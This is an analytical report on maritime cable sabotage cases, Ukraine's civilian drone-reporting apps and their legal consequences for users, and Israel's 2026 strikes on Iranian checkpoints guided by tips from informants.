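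The radio check failed in this case because the people who answered did not tell the truth. If the authorities had insisted on seeing the anchors, or had listened for sounds on the seabed, they might have saved four cables.

The false answers do not show what the crew intended at the start. A saboteur would lie, but so might an officer who had just realised what the ship was doing and feared the consequences. Martin (2026), in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*, reports that the Helsinki Court of Appeal accepted that the anchor might first have fallen by accident, but held that what happened after the authorities made contact was not accidental. The crew could therefore have knowingly carried on after an accident, without any Russian plot. According to The Moscow Times (2025), the original trial did not address whether Russia was responsible.

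Jurisdiction caused the longest dispute. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case against the captain and two other officers. It treated the damage as an "incident of navigation" under Article 97 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so only the ship's flag state, the Cook Islands, or the officers' home countries, Georgia and India, could prosecute. Critics pointed out that this would let a ship registered in a country with little interest in the matter break cables with impunity.

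On 27 August 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned most of this ruling. It found that the alleged crimes had taken place partly in Finland, because they affected power and communications there, and that the officers' later conduct fell outside Article 97. It sent the case back to the District Court for a trial on the merits. The three men had already left the country, and the Supreme Court could still hear an appeal if it granted leave. The owners of Estlink 2 want about €105 million from the officers, nearly half of it for income lost during the roughly six months the cable was out of service.

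In a later case, the cargo ship Fitburg dragged a damaged anchor along the Baltic seabed for about 130 km on 31 December 2025 and damaged another cable. The defence planned to argue that Finland had no jurisdiction, but a Finnish court convicted the Russian captain and an Azerbaijani crew member on 5 November 2026, as The Irish Times' *Finland court convicts Russian captain, Azerbaijani crew member over Baltic cable damage* (2026) reports. The captain received a prison sentence, according to Euronews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain over Baltic Sea cable sabotage* (2026).

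### Has the watching worked?

The Fitburg case also raises doubts about the warning systems. At 8 knots, the ship would have taken nearly nine hours to cover 130 km, and by then the JEF and NATO had been watching the Baltic for almost a year. Either nobody flagged the ship in time or the warning did not stop it.

Lord Coaker, a British defence minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that the JEF had handed Nordic Warden over to NATO's Baltic Sentry mission, which began in January 2025 (the UK Defence Journal gives no date for the handover). In October 2025 a NATO official said that the alliance had seen no malign damage since January 2025, but had no data on whether suspicious behaviour had become less common. In June 2026 a NATO spokesman told journalists that the alliance now responded to suspicious incidents 17 times faster (European Pravda, 2026). The value of this depends on how long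 responses took before. A cut from 17 hours to one could have saved several cables from the Eagle S, but a cut from 17 minutes to one would have made little difference.

The lull in 2025 is also weak evidence. At the earlier rate of four cases in 477 days, one would expect about 2.8 cases between the Vezhen and the Fitburg. If the Fitburg was the only comparable case in that period, chance alone would produce a count that low more than one time in five. Governments also started the patrols after an unusually bad few months, so a quieter spell was likely anyway. Thomas raises the same problem on the closing slide, asking whether the JEF is succeeding if it cannot measure its effect.

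Even an accurate warning may not lead to action. At a May 2026 hearing of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, published as *Undersea cables* (2026), the MP Mike Martin said 63 sanctioned Russian vessels had passed through UK territorial waters since March. The armed forces minister, Al Carns, confirmed that Britain had stopped none of them and explained that each boarding needed its own legal basis.

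### Sabotage or accident

Officials from several countries around the North and Baltic seas told Martin's publication, The Record, that their governments were increasingly confident the Baltic cable breaks were accidents. This view fits general figures from the European Subsea Cables Association, an industry body, which attributes 70% to 80% of cable faults to fishing or dragged anchors and says sabotage is rare. The shadow fleet's old, badly maintained ships could plausibly have more than their share of such accidents.

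These figures cannot rule out sabotage in a particular case, though, because a saboteur who uses an anchor wants the damage to be counted as an accident. The Chinese-flagged Yi Peng 3 dragged its anchor for 330 km in November 2024 and damaged two cables. Swedish investigators boarded it more than a month later, under Chinese supervision, and were not allowed to record interviews. By then the ship's voyage recorder had overwritten the relevant data, and the investigators could not determine whether the damage was deliberate. Even if a fast alert came too late to save the cable, it might get investigators on board while the evidence still exists.

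Russia is preparing to attack cables. *NATO Allies Foil Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Plot* (McFarlane and Slattery, 2026) reports that NATO countries caught Russian submarines near Svalbard in the spring of 2026 training to use a secret weapon. This makes Russian sabotage in the Baltic more believable, but it is not evidence about the Eagle S, and submarines do not broadcast AIS. The British parliamentary committee accepted that severe disruption was unlikely outside a period of heightened tension, but criticised people in government and industry who saw little point in preparing for a coordinated attack.

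Someone guarding a cable has to respond differently to sabotage and accidents. A visible patrol may deter a saboteur but does nothing about a crew that hasn't noticed its anchor is down. A radio call may be enough for that crew, but a saboteur will say that the anchors are secured.

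## ePPO: Ukrainian civilians reporting drones and missiles

ePPO is a phone app that lets Ukrainian civilians report drones, missiles and aircraft to the country's air defences, which Ukrainians abbreviate as PPO. A volunteer design group called Technari released it in October 2022, when Russia was starting to launch Iranian-designed Shahed drones in large numbers. Nordic Warden's software raises alerts about ships and people check them. With ePPO, people raise the alerts and software combines them into a track.

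### What radar misses

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides low aircraft from distant radars. A radar can detect an object up to roughly 4.1 × (√*a* + √*h*) kilometres away, where *a* and *h* are the heights of the antenna and the object in metres. A radar on a 10-metre mast can detect an aircraft flying at 3,000 metres from about 240 km away, but a drone at 50 metres from only about 42 km. On flat ground, three such radars could in theory detect aircraft at 3,000 metres across the roughly 480,000 square kilometres that Ukraine controls. Detecting drones at 50 metres across the same area would take almost 90, and hills and buildings would still leave gaps.

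Two military lawyers, Michael Schmitt and William Biggerstaff, explain in the Lieber Institute's *Are Civilians Reporting With Cell Phones Directly Participating in Hostilities?* (2022) that Shaheds are also small and largely non-metallic, which weakens their radar echo. But they are slow and loud, so people underneath usually notice them. Russia's Kalibr cruise missiles fly low too, and people on the ground can easily see them. A witness can report a position, a rough direction and an opinion about what the object is, often from a place that radar doesn't cover.

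### From a button to a track

New users install ePPO and log in through Diia, the government app that Ukrainians use to file taxes and renew passports. They then tap a test button, according to instructions that Mezha published in October 2022. When users see or hear a target, they choose its type, point the phone towards it and press a big red button. The phone adds its location and compass direction. The report appears on air-defence maps two to seven seconds later, according to Ukrinform's *EPPO app helps Ukraine close sky by 80%*. In that time, a Shahed flying at 180 km/h travels 100 to 350 metres, and a cruise missile flying at 840 km/h travels 0.5 to 1.6 km.

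One report gives a direction but no distance. Suppose one user points due north while another, 2 km to the east, points north-west. The two lines cross 2 km north of the first user, so the drone is probably there. Phone compasses and human ears are imprecise, though. If the second user's direction is wrong by up to 10 degrees, the lines could cross anywhere from 1.4 to 2.9 km north of the first user.

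Reports of the same drone at different times give its speed and heading. Suppose someone reports a drone overhead at 9 p.m., and someone in a village 9 km to the north-west reports one at 9.03. If both heard the same drone, it is flying north-west at 180 km/h and should be 30 km beyond the second village at 9.13. The reports are more likely to match if the reported type of target flies at about that speed. Two reports of a Shahed that imply 540 km/h must come from different drones, or one of them is wrong.

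Small errors in the reports become large errors in the forecast. If the drone passed 1 km to one side of the first witness and 1 km to the other side of the second, the forecast for 9.13 will be nearly 8 km off. If the witnesses were 36 km apart, the same errors would put a ten-minute forecast less than 3 km off. If the second witness takes an extra 30 seconds to find the app, the calculated speed falls to 154 km/h. The forecast therefore improves as more people along the route report, unless the drone turns.

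The harder problem during a large attack is deciding which reports belong together. Russia launched 5,059 long-range drones in February 2026, an average of 181 a night, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. When several drones cross the same district within minutes, the reports can fit more than one set of tracks, and speed alone may not show which set is correct. Radar or another sensor can help by confirming one position on a track.

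At first only the military saw the forecasts. In August 2023 Technari's founder, Hennadiy Suldin, announced that ordinary users would get warnings too, according to Media Center Ukraine's *The ePPO app (electronic air defense forces app) will now notify users* (2023). He explained that many people ignore air-raid alarms. An alarm for a whole region is a false alarm for most people who hear it, so a warning about a particular flight path should be easier to take seriously. The forecast covers the next ten minutes, and Small Wars Journal also gives the warning time as ten minutes. People near the start of a track will get less warning, because somebody has to report the drone before the software can forecast its route.

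A lack of warning may simply mean that nobody has reported the drone. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Is a Russian drone near you right now?* that the makers of a public drone-tracking map similarly caution that some drones never appear on it, so an empty screen does not prove that people are safe.

### Use, interceptions and the 80% claim

Ukrainians downloaded ePPO more than 180,000 times in its first weeks. By August 2023 it had 343,000 users, and by 2026 more than 850,000 people had verified their identity to use it. Users had sent over 4 million reports by December 2025, an average of about 3,500 a day since the launch. Suldin counted only 530 alerts during one mass missile attack in 2023, so either use has grown steeply since or the total includes other messages, such as tests.

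Where users are matters more than how many there are. Suldin quoted air-defence gunners as saying that one signal from a village is worth ten from a city. This makes sense because people in a city are close together, so their reports mostly confirm each other, and the drone may have reached its target by the time they send them. A single report from a village may be the only evidence that a drone has crossed a gap in radar coverage.

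The best-known official claim is that ePPO helps "close the sky by 80%". Kateryna Chernohorenko, then a deputy defence minister, made it in a Facebook post more than two years after the launch. Ukrinform quotes no method for the figure. The 80% could be the share of Ukraine with a user in earshot, the share of targets that someone reports, or the share of shootdowns in which a report helped.

The app's users could in theory have been within earshot of drones over 80% of the territory that Ukraine controls. If a person can hear a Shahed from 2 km away, this would take about 31,000 evenly spaced listeners, and the app had 200,000 active users at the time. But those users were not evenly spaced, and many would have been asleep during night attacks. Coverage would also vary from hour to hour, so a single percentage would not describe it well.

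If the claim is about shootdowns, there is no public evidence for it. The air force does publish each weapon's share of shootdowns. *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) quotes an air-force commander who put the interceptor drones' share of destroyed drones at 30%. Those shares are fairly easy to count because one weapon usually destroys each drone. Detection is harder to credit because several sensors may have found the drone first. To calculate ePPO's contribution, the air force would have to know which targets its crews would have missed without the app.

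The first confirmed success came on 22 October 2022, when several people in southern Ukraine reported a Kalibr missile that radar had not detected, and a mobile air-defence crew shot it down. According to *Crowdsourced War* (Hathaway, Pe'er and Vera, 2025), reports have helped destroy many more targets since, but Ukraine has released few details for security reasons. In Media Center Ukraine's *ePPO app has been in operation for a year* (2023), Suldin credits the app with saving hundreds of lives but doesn't show how he calculated this. The app has clearly helped in some cases, but the number is unknown.

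### Microphones that do the same job

Ukraine also detects low-flying drones with microphones. Defense One's *Ukraine’s cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024) describes a network called Sky Fortress, which then had almost 10,000 acoustic sensors. Each sensor picks up the sound of a drone's engine and sends the data to a central computer. The computer uses data from several sensors to calculate the drone's position, direction and speed, and alerts gun crews through tablets.

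In SOFX's *Ukraine’s Innovative Sky Fortress System Successfully Counters Russian Drones*, General James Hecker, then the commander of US air forces in Europe, says each sensor costs $400 to $500. At that price, 9,500 sensors cost less than $5 million, about the price of one Patriot missile. The same article reports that Ukraine shot down 80 of the 84 drones in one attack. That 95% rate is for all of Ukraine's air defence on one night and doesn't measure how many drones the microphones detected.

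Other figures for the network are hard to reconcile. Tom Goffus, a NATO official, said that acoustic sensors covered the whole country below 1,000 metres for less than €50 million, according to Euromaidan Press' *“It’s crazy!” NATO marvels at Ukraine’s cheap acoustic sensor system*. That sum may include computers, installation and other networks. However, NATO's *UAS acoustic sensor systems for artillery and drone threat detection* (2026) lists expanding coverage as a remaining challenge. To cover the whole country, each of 9,500 sensors would have to cover about 50 square kilometres and hear a drone at least 4 km away, which seems optimistic in wind or beside a motorway. NATO has committed money for another 15,000 sensors, according to United24 Media's *Sky Fortress*.

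Microphones work all night, emit no signal that an enemy could detect or jam, and put nobody in legal danger. A person can see as well as hear, can tell a missile from a drone, and may notice an engine that the software has not been trained to recognise. Microphones and people work best together, because microphones can corroborate people's reports and are not influenced by rumours or the app's own warnings.

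### Mistaken and deliberate false reports

Technari requires users to log in through Diia partly to prevent false reports, including those from Russia. A Russian intelligence officer cannot easily create 1,000 accounts, and a Ukrainian who sends false reports risks being traced. But the login only confirms who owns the account. It doesn't verify that a report is accurate, and it would not stop a Ukrainian who works for Russia or someone who takes over a verified user's phone.

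Checking for agreement among witnesses is very effective at filtering out independent mistakes. If one verified user in 10,000 pressed the button by mistake during an eight-hour night, there would be 85 false reports. If these were spread evenly over Ukrainian-controlled territory, two of them would fall within 5 km and five minutes of each other on only about one night in 80. Mistakes would coincide more often in cities, where users live close together, but still not very often.

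A mistake that several witnesses make for the same reason is much harder to filter out. If a Ukrainian helicopter flew low over a row of villages at 180 km/h, the reports would form a convincing track of a Shahed, and the military could find the error only by checking its own flight records. ePPO's warnings may also influence the reports. Someone who has just learned that a drone is approaching may mistake a distant lorry for it, and the report will seem to confirm the forecast. Counting that report as confirmation is the same error as counting a tip that a flag prompted. The software could reduce this error by giving less weight to reports from people it has just warned.

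Requiring reports to agree would also discard the lone report from a village, which is the kind gunners value most. A sensible compromise is to show a single report as uncertain and use it to direct a radar or a crew's attention, but to wait for corroboration before firing anything expensive.

Outlier detection flags reports that do not fit the others, such as a drone that appears to jump 50 km in a minute. Small Wars Journal compares this to the software banks use to detect money laundering. Outlier detection can remove crude errors, but it would also flag the first report of a new drone. It would miss false reports from a group of liars who agree on a plausible route. It would also miss a real but unarmed decoy, since everyone who reported it would be telling the truth.

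False warnings can also deceive the public. At the start of November 2026, Air Alert, an official Ukrainian app separate from ePPO, sent false warnings. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine’s Air Alert app was warn of radiation, chemicals, and street fighting*, reports that some were in Russian and mentioned Russia's Oreshnik missile, and that the air force said enemy interference was the likely cause. Checks on ePPO's witnesses would not have helped, because no false witness was involved. By 13 November, Air Alert was showing drone positions again, but only to people who logged in through Diia. 24 Kanal (2026) explained that the login requirement was meant to make it harder for Russia to get data on the drones' routes. A live map of detected drones also shows an attacker where the gaps in detection are.

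### The Red Cross's three-part test

People who report a missile may be giving up their legal protection from attack. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, civilians have that protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance on what this means. An act counts as direct participation only if it meets all three of these conditions:

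1. **Harm.** The act is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or damage people or objects that the law protects from attack.
2. **Direct causation.** The act causes the harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific military operation that does.
3. **Belligerent nexus.** The purpose of the act is to support one side in the conflict and harm the other.

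The guidance is influential, but James (2022) points out in *Military Information Sharing by Ukrainian Citizens in the Digital Environment* that it is not settled law. The ICRC had hoped the experts it consulted would reach a consensus, but they did not.

Schmitt and Biggerstaff conclude that making an ePPO report counts as direct participation in hostilities. Shooting down a missile harms Russia's military operations, and the harm only has to be likely, so a report counts even if someone else has already reported the same missile. The report is also part of an operation that may destroy the missile within seconds, and the app's purpose is to help the air defences. Hathaway and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war lists being a member of a ground observer corps as an example of direct participation.

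An app that only warned civilians would be different. In the Lieber Institute's *Using Cellphones to Gather and Transmit Military Information, A Postscript* (2022), Schmitt argues that users of Sentry, which warned Syrians of air strikes, kept their protection because its purpose was to get civilians to shelter, even if soldiers sometimes took shelter too. ePPO now also warns civilians. But Schmitt accepts that an act can have more than one purpose, so the warnings probably don't restore its users' protection as long as their reports also go to the gunners.

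### Reports of troops through eVorog

eVorog, or "e-Enemy", is a chatbot that the Ukrainian government launched in March 2022 so that people could report Russian soldiers and vehicles. Users log in through Diia and send photos, videos and locations. Early in the war, when Russian armoured vehicles with missile launchers entered a neighbourhood in southern Ukraine, people in almost every apartment on two streets reported them, according to the digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Ukrainians have sent 663,000 reports, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainians send 663,000 reports via chatbot to help Army*.

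Reporting the position of a column that Ukrainian artillery can hit within minutes meets all three conditions of the test. Sending a photo of a looted house, which eVorog also accepts as evidence for prosecutors, ordinarily does not. Reporting the location of a barracks is harder to classify if the location goes into a database and may lead to a strike months later. The ICRC's guidance treats providing tactical information for a particular attack as direct participation, but not providing general intelligence. The sender often cannot know whether a report will be used for a particular attack or as general intelligence.

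James argues that the third condition depends on the nature of the act, not the person's intent, so even a careless social media video of a Russian convoy might meet it. Schmitt makes an exception for people who have no reason to know that they are helping a military operation. That could protect someone who posts a video without thinking, but not an eVorog user, because the bot replies that each "shot" sent to it means one less enemy.

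Some lawyers do not accept that using these apps normally amounts to direct participation. An article reposted by Practice Source argues that it does so only in exceptional circumstances. That view is easier to defend for eVorog, since many of its reports may never lead to an attack, than for ePPO, whose reports are useful for only a few minutes.

### When protection returns

Lawyers disagree more about how long the loss of protection lasts. The table compares the ICRC's guidance, the view of Schmitt and Biggerstaff, and the broadest reading that Hathaway and colleagues consider.

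| What the user is doing | ICRC guidance | Schmitt and Biggerstaff | Broadest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the app but is not using it | Protected | Protected, unless the user got it for a planned spotting mission | Possibly a lawful target |
| Looking for targets or sending a report | Lawful target | Lawful target | Lawful target |
| Has sent one report and stopped looking | Protected | Protected | Possibly a lawful target |
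| Between reports, after making a habit of it | Protected | Lawful target until clearly giving up | Lawful target until permanently giving up |

The readings differ greatly in how many people they make lawful targets. If each of the 4 million ePPO reports took 30 seconds, an average of about 1.2 people were sending one at any moment between the launch and December 2025. On the narrowest reading, therefore, one or two people in the whole country were lawful targets at a time, plus anyone who was actively looking for drones. The broadest reading could include everyone with the app.

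Under the ICRC's approach, a civilian can lose and regain protection repeatedly, which lawyers call the "revolving door". Schmitt and Biggerstaff consider this unworkable for soldiers, who would have to hold their fire whenever a regular spotter paused. They would put the risk of a misunderstanding on the spotter, who had no right to take part in the fighting. Hathaway and colleagues reply that nobody has defined how many reports make a pattern or how a user could show an enemy that they have stopped. Russian soldiers at the front cannot see whether a user has deleted the app.

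Their objection is convincing, but they probably overstate the number of people affected by stressing that 19 million phones had Diia in 2023. ePPO is a separate app that uses Diia for logging in, so someone may have Diia to file taxes without using ePPO to report missiles.

Direct participation does not itself break the law of war, but an attacker does not have to count direct participants when weighing a strike's expected harm to civilians against its military advantage. A captured user has no right to prisoner-of-war status and may face trial under the captor's domestic law.

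### Users under occupation

These distinctions have little practical effect for someone in Kyiv. A missile crew hundreds of kilometres away cannot identify the person who sent a report, and Russia attacks Ukrainian cities anyway. They matter more under occupation, where a soldier can stop people in the street and search their phones.

In the village of Motyzhyn, near Kyiv, Russian troops executed Hennadiy Merchynskyi after finding pictures of their tanks on his phone. A Russian defector who had been in Bucha told CNN that his unit had orders to kill anyone who shared information about its position, and was allowed to shoot people who had a phone. *Smart Tactics or Risky Behaviour?* (Winther and Nilsson, 2023) mentions the possibility that Russia planted this story as an excuse for the killings. Even if the story is true, it is no defence, because having a phone is not direct participation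 in hostilities and the law requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Soldiers also may not execute a person they have captured, whatever that person has reported.

The Ukrainian government has nonetheless asked people in occupied areas to send reports. In April 2024 Fedorov asked residents of Crimea to use eVorog to report the locations of Russia's Bastion missile systems, their refuelling stations and the soldiers who maintain them. He told them to delete their messages and pictures afterwards. Deleting them might help someone pass a checkpoint, but it won't remove traces the phone has left on a network Russia controls. Hathaway and colleagues found no official announcement for either eVorog or ePPO that warned users about direct participation in hostilities.

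James advises civilians who share such information to wait before publishing it and to move as far from the fighting as they can. This would make them safer, but the delay would make a report of moving vehicles almost useless to the artillery. A government that asks for immediate reports is asking people to accept more risk, and they can't weigh that risk properly if nobody tells them about it.

### Plans to use such apps elsewhere

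Russia introduced a similar app, Radar, in late 2023, after Ukraine began striking Russian territory. It warns users that knowingly sending false information is a crime, but does not mention their legal protection. The US military has tested CARPE Dronvm, an app that feeds photos of drones to air defences. Its developer, MITRE, also promotes it for first responders, most of whom are civilians.

A Small Wars Journal article proposes that special forces give apps like ePPO to communities threatened by drug cartels' drones and to resistance movements under repressive governments. Phones are common enough, with 116 subscriptions for every 100 people in Mexico. But much of what makes ePPO work would be missing. People who fear corrupt officials will not log in through a government app, and accepting anonymous reports would let the cartels send false ones. Cartel drones may also be quieter than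 Shaheds and take off much closer to their targets. A drone launched 5 km away and flying at 60 km/h arrives in five minutes, which leaves little time to collect reports and forecast its route.

In a country at peace, a smaller share of reports would also be of real attacks, because almost every reported drone there is harmless or not a drone at all. With 181 drones over Ukraine on an average night, a loud engine overhead at 3 a.m. is quite likely to be one of them.

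A Small Wars Journal article recommends assessing users' legal status before distributing an app. An article from SWCS, the US Army's special-warfare school, proposes using citizens as sensors at the start of an invasion and says governments must tell them that reporting enemy movements will make them direct participants in hostilities.

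## Tips from Iranians and Israeli strikes in 2026

In March 2026 Israeli officials said that people in Iran had sent them the locations of security forces and that drones had then attacked some of those places. Unlike ePPO's users, who report weapons in flight, the Iranians were reporting men at roadblocks, so a mistaken report could lead to a strike that killed whoever was standing there.

The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran on 28 February. Israel's targets included the Basij, a volunteer militia under the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps that had helped crush mass protests in January. Basij checkpoints had multiplied across Tehran. AP's *Israel strikes Iran’s feared Basij from commanders down to street level* reports that many were just a line of traffic cones and a few vehicles, and that militia members there searched cars and sometimes demanded to see people's phones.

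### What officials said and what others could confirm

On the evening of 11 March, drones struck several checkpoints in Tehran. A senior Israeli security official told The Wall Street Journal that tips from Iranians, sent through Persian-language social media accounts run by Israel, had helped guide the attack. According to i24NEWS's *Israel is relying on information from Iranians on the ground* (2026), the official also said that Israel verified such information before acting on it, but no published report explains how.

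Two days after the strikes, Reuters published a separate account, *Israel targets Iranian checkpoints using tip-offs from informants, source says* (Rose, 2026), which cites an anonymous source "briefed on Israel's military strategy". The source said informants in Tehran had supplied the locations of three checkpoints that Israel had struck, but could not confirm whether these were among the Basij positions the military had announced. The story does not mention verification.

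The two accounts agree on the main point, but they corroborate each other only weakly, since both may come from the same few people. Israel also had a motive to publicise the tips, because Basij members are easier to frighten if they think any passer-by might report them. Publicly, the military said only that its own intelligence had guided the strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

The Wall Street Journal (2026) published a longer report about a week later, after seeing target lists and damage assessments. Israeli security officials told the newspaper that tips had guided the checkpoint attacks "in many cases". The report also says ordinary Iranians revealed where the Basij's commander, Gholamreza Soleimani, was hiding with his deputies. He was in a tent in a wooded part of Tehran, and an Israeli strike killed him there on 17 March.

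There is good evidence that the strikes took place. Fars, a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guard, named four locations and reported at least ten deaths on the first night. The monitoring group ACLED recorded attacks that day in Karaj and Shiraz as well as Tehran. AP verified a video of vehicles burning at a checkpoint on 17 March and matched the location to footage released by the Israeli military.

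There is also good evidence that people were sending locations. AP found Iranians posting them openly and tagging the Israeli military's Persian-language account, sometimes in the name of protesters killed nearby. But nobody outside the Israeli government can check whether a particular tip led to a particular strike, or how many tips Israel rejected. Drones might have found many of the checkpoints without tips, because a roadblock on a main road is easy to see from the air.

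### What verification could consist of

Several reports of the same place would be weak confirmation. Iranians also shared checkpoint locations to warn commuters about traffic, so ten messages might all come from one post.

Israel had other sources besides tips. A senior Israeli defence official said in NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026) that hacked traffic cameras in Tehran had helped locate Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Cameras like these could confirm a checkpoint on some roads, and so could phone signals. The Media Line's *Israeli Attacks on Checkpoints Have Spread Fear Among the Basij* describes a recording, apparently of a Basij commander, who warns that many phones in one place can reveal a position. A drone could also watch the place before firing. Earlier in the war, Israel similarly watched sports complexes fill with security personnel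 before bombing them.

Drone footage is stronger evidence for a tip when it shows something rarely seen at the places named in false tips. Suppose one tip in ten is false. If a drone sees men stopping cars at 90% of real checkpoints but at only 1% of the places in false tips, a sighting raises the odds that the tip is true from 9:1 to 810:1. Hideouts in ordinary buildings are harder to confirm. If the drone sees men coming and going at 90% of real hideouts and 30% of the other buildings, a sighting raises the odds only to 27:1, so about one in 28 of the buildings identified this way would be innocent.

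Soleimani's tent was closer to the second case. From above, a militia commander's tent may look like anyone else's, and the war had displaced about 3.2 million people by late March. To confirm a tip like this, analysts would need to identify someone inside, perhaps by a phone, a voice or a known bodyguard.

Tips also go out of date quickly. Iran International's *Israel uses new AI drone swarms to target Iran’s security forces* (2026) cites viewers' reports of checkpoints that moved or disappeared within hours or days. A last look before firing can show that a checkpoint is gone, but it won't show that the men in a building left the night before and a family moved back in.

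No published account describes AI sorting or checking these tips. Unnamed sources told Iran International that Israeli drones carried a large database of targets and AI that could recognise faces, but they did not link this technology to tips. Human Rights Activists in Iran's *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop* (2026), written with the monitoring groups Airwars and CIVIC, concludes that AI's precise role in the campaign is unclear. Software could plausibly translate messages and group those about the same street. It could also match a name in a tip to a high score in a system like Lavender, though the tip and the score might not be independent.

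### Grudges, rewards and planted tips

Israel began asking Iranians for information before the war. The Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, opened a Persian-language Telegram channel in December 2025 with instructions for making contact safely. AFP's *Inside Mossad’s wartime outreach to Iranians* (2026) reports that the channel had about 48,000 subscribers and that the Mossad urged them on 6 March to "keep sending your field reports". A later appeal to people with knowledge of the nuclear industry promised that "your future is guaranteed", according to The Jerusalem Post. There is no public evidence that Israel paid for the locations of checkpoints.

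Revenge was a more obvious motive. Security forces had killed thousands of protesters in January, so someone who had lost a relative had good reason to report a real checkpoint. The same anger could lead someone to report a neighbour who had left the Basij years earlier. Personal grudges have little influence on drone sightings in Ukraine because people are reporting a Shahed rather than someone they know.

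Iran's intelligence services could also send tips. A false tip might lure a drone towards air defences or embarrass Israel by causing it to strike a school. ePPO's identity checks make such deception harder, but Israel cannot require identification from people who risk execution if Iran discovers who they are. No planted tip has been publicly revealed in this campaign, though neither government would be likely to announce one.

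The best-documented cases of bad denunciations come from Afghanistan and Pakistan after the US invasion of 2001. US aircraft dropped leaflets that promised "wealth and power beyond your dreams" for help catching al-Qaeda and Taliban members. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in his memoir *In the Line of Fire* (2006) that his country had handed 369 captives to the United States and earned bounties worth millions of dollars.

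In 2006 Mark and Joshua Denbeaux, lawyers who worked with Seton Hall University, analysed the US government's summaries of its evidence against 517 prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. They reported that US forces had captured only 5% of the prisoners. Pakistan or the Northern Alliance, an Afghan force allied with the United States, had captured 86% and handed them over while large bounties were on offer. In the summaries, the government did not accuse 55% of the prisoners of any hostile act against the United States or its allies, and described only 8% as al-Qaeda fighters.

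These figures do not show how many denunciations were false. Not every captor received a bounty, and some who did had caught the right man. In 2007 the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reassessed almost the same files at the Defense Department's request and classed 73% of the prisoners as a "demonstrated threat". The two teams disagreed mainly about what counted as a threat, and both relied on allegations that no court had tested. The United States appears to have paid for many captives without being able to tell which were dangerous, and then spent years trying to find out.

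Unlike a prisoner, a person killed because of a false tip cannot dispute it. In August 2008, US and Afghan forces attacked the Afghan village of Azizabad. The United Nations counted about 90 civilians killed, and the US military counted 33. An Afghan court later sentenced a man to death for supplying the false information that led to the attack. The US inquiry had found the intelligence credible, so professional review neither prevented the error nor revealed it afterwards.

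### The attacker's duty to verify

The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Israel, the United States and Iran have not ratified Additional Protocol I, which details this duty, but the duty binds them as customary law. So does the rule that people count as civilians in case of doubt.

Amnesty International's *Deadly US-Israeli strikes on densely populated Tehran neighbourhoods must be independently investigated* (2026) lists verification as one of several precautions an attacker must take. The attacker must also choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, weigh the expected harm against the military advantage, and warn civilians where feasible. If it becomes apparent that an attack would be unlawful, the attacker must cancel it.

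Feasible precautions depend on the time and equipment available. Operators of a drone that can circle for hours have more opportunity to check a tip than a pilot making a single pass, so they are legally expected to do more. They can also wait for traffic to clear. Israeli footage of the strike on 17 March shows a bus and cars passing the checkpoint, and rights monitors say some attacks took place in busy daytime hours. A warning would usually defeat the purpose of a strike because the targeted men would leave, but a short one might still have moved drivers away.

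Not everyone at a confirmed checkpoint is necessarily a lawful target. Members of a state's armed forces generally are, and the Basij is under the Revolutionary Guard's command. But the Iran expert Hamidreza Azizi told AP that most Basij volunteers are unarmed and do political or ideological work. A volunteer who is not part of the armed forces loses protection from attack only while directly participating in hostilities, and searching commuters' cars may not qualify. An Israeli official quoted in Ynet's *Iranians send Israel locations of Basij fighters hiding across Tehran* said the aim was to "weaken the repression apparatus" so that people could take to the streets. Repressing protesters does not by itself amount to taking part in a war with Israel, so the legal case for striking them has to depend on the Basij's military role.

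Two other failures in this war involved no tip. A strike on a school in Minab on 28 February killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Preliminary findings suggest that the United States used outdated intelligence, although the building had been recognisable as a school since at least 2016. Amnesty International found that air strikes in three Tehran neighbourhoods killed at least 41 civilians between 1 and 13 March. The likely targets were two police stations and a Basij facility. Even if these targets were lawful and correctly located, Israel or the United States still had to consider the homes and cafés around them.

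### Who died at the checkpoints

The Wall Street Journal reported that the drones killed two to four security personnel at a time. Human Rights Activists in Iran's *A Ceasefire Does Not Shield Children from the IRGC's Unlawful Recruitment Practices* (2026) gives a much lower figure of about one casualty per attack, based on the 43 attacks on checkpoints and 44 casualties the organisation had verified by April. At the newspaper's rate, those attacks would have killed 86 to 172 people.

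Part of the gap probably exists because the organisation counts only what at least two independent sources confirm, which makes its total a minimum. The total does not show how many of the 44 were civilians, so nobody can use it to calculate how often the strikes hit the wrong people.

One of the dead was Alireza Jafari, an 11-year-old who was helping at a Basij checkpoint in Tehran on 11 March. According to the BBC, his mother said his father had taken him because only four people were available to staff it. The Israeli military told the BBC it could not verify the strike without coordinates. It isn't publicly known whether the drone's operators could see that a child was there or whether a tip led to the attack, though a tip about the checkpoint could have been accurate.

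On 26 March the Revolutionary Guard began recruiting children as young as 12 for work that included checkpoint duty, and called on parents to send them at night. From then on, an attacker had to expect that children might be at a checkpoint. Striking at night would reduce the danger to passing drivers but not to these children.

### Arrests, executions and the internet blackout

Within days of the first checkpoint strikes, Iran arrested people for sending locations. Reuters (2026) reported on 15 March that authorities in the north-west had detained 20 people accused of giving Israel the positions of military and security assets. By 23 March, Iran had arrested about 500 people across the country on espionage charges, according to The New Arab's *Iran detains 500 on 'espionage' charges as wartime crackdown on information tightens* (2026). The official total of arrests for alleged cooperation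 with Israel later passed 3,000, according to The Yeshiva World's *More Than 3,000 Arrested on Allegations of Cooperation With Israel*. These totals cover many kinds of accusation and do not show how many people had sent a tip.

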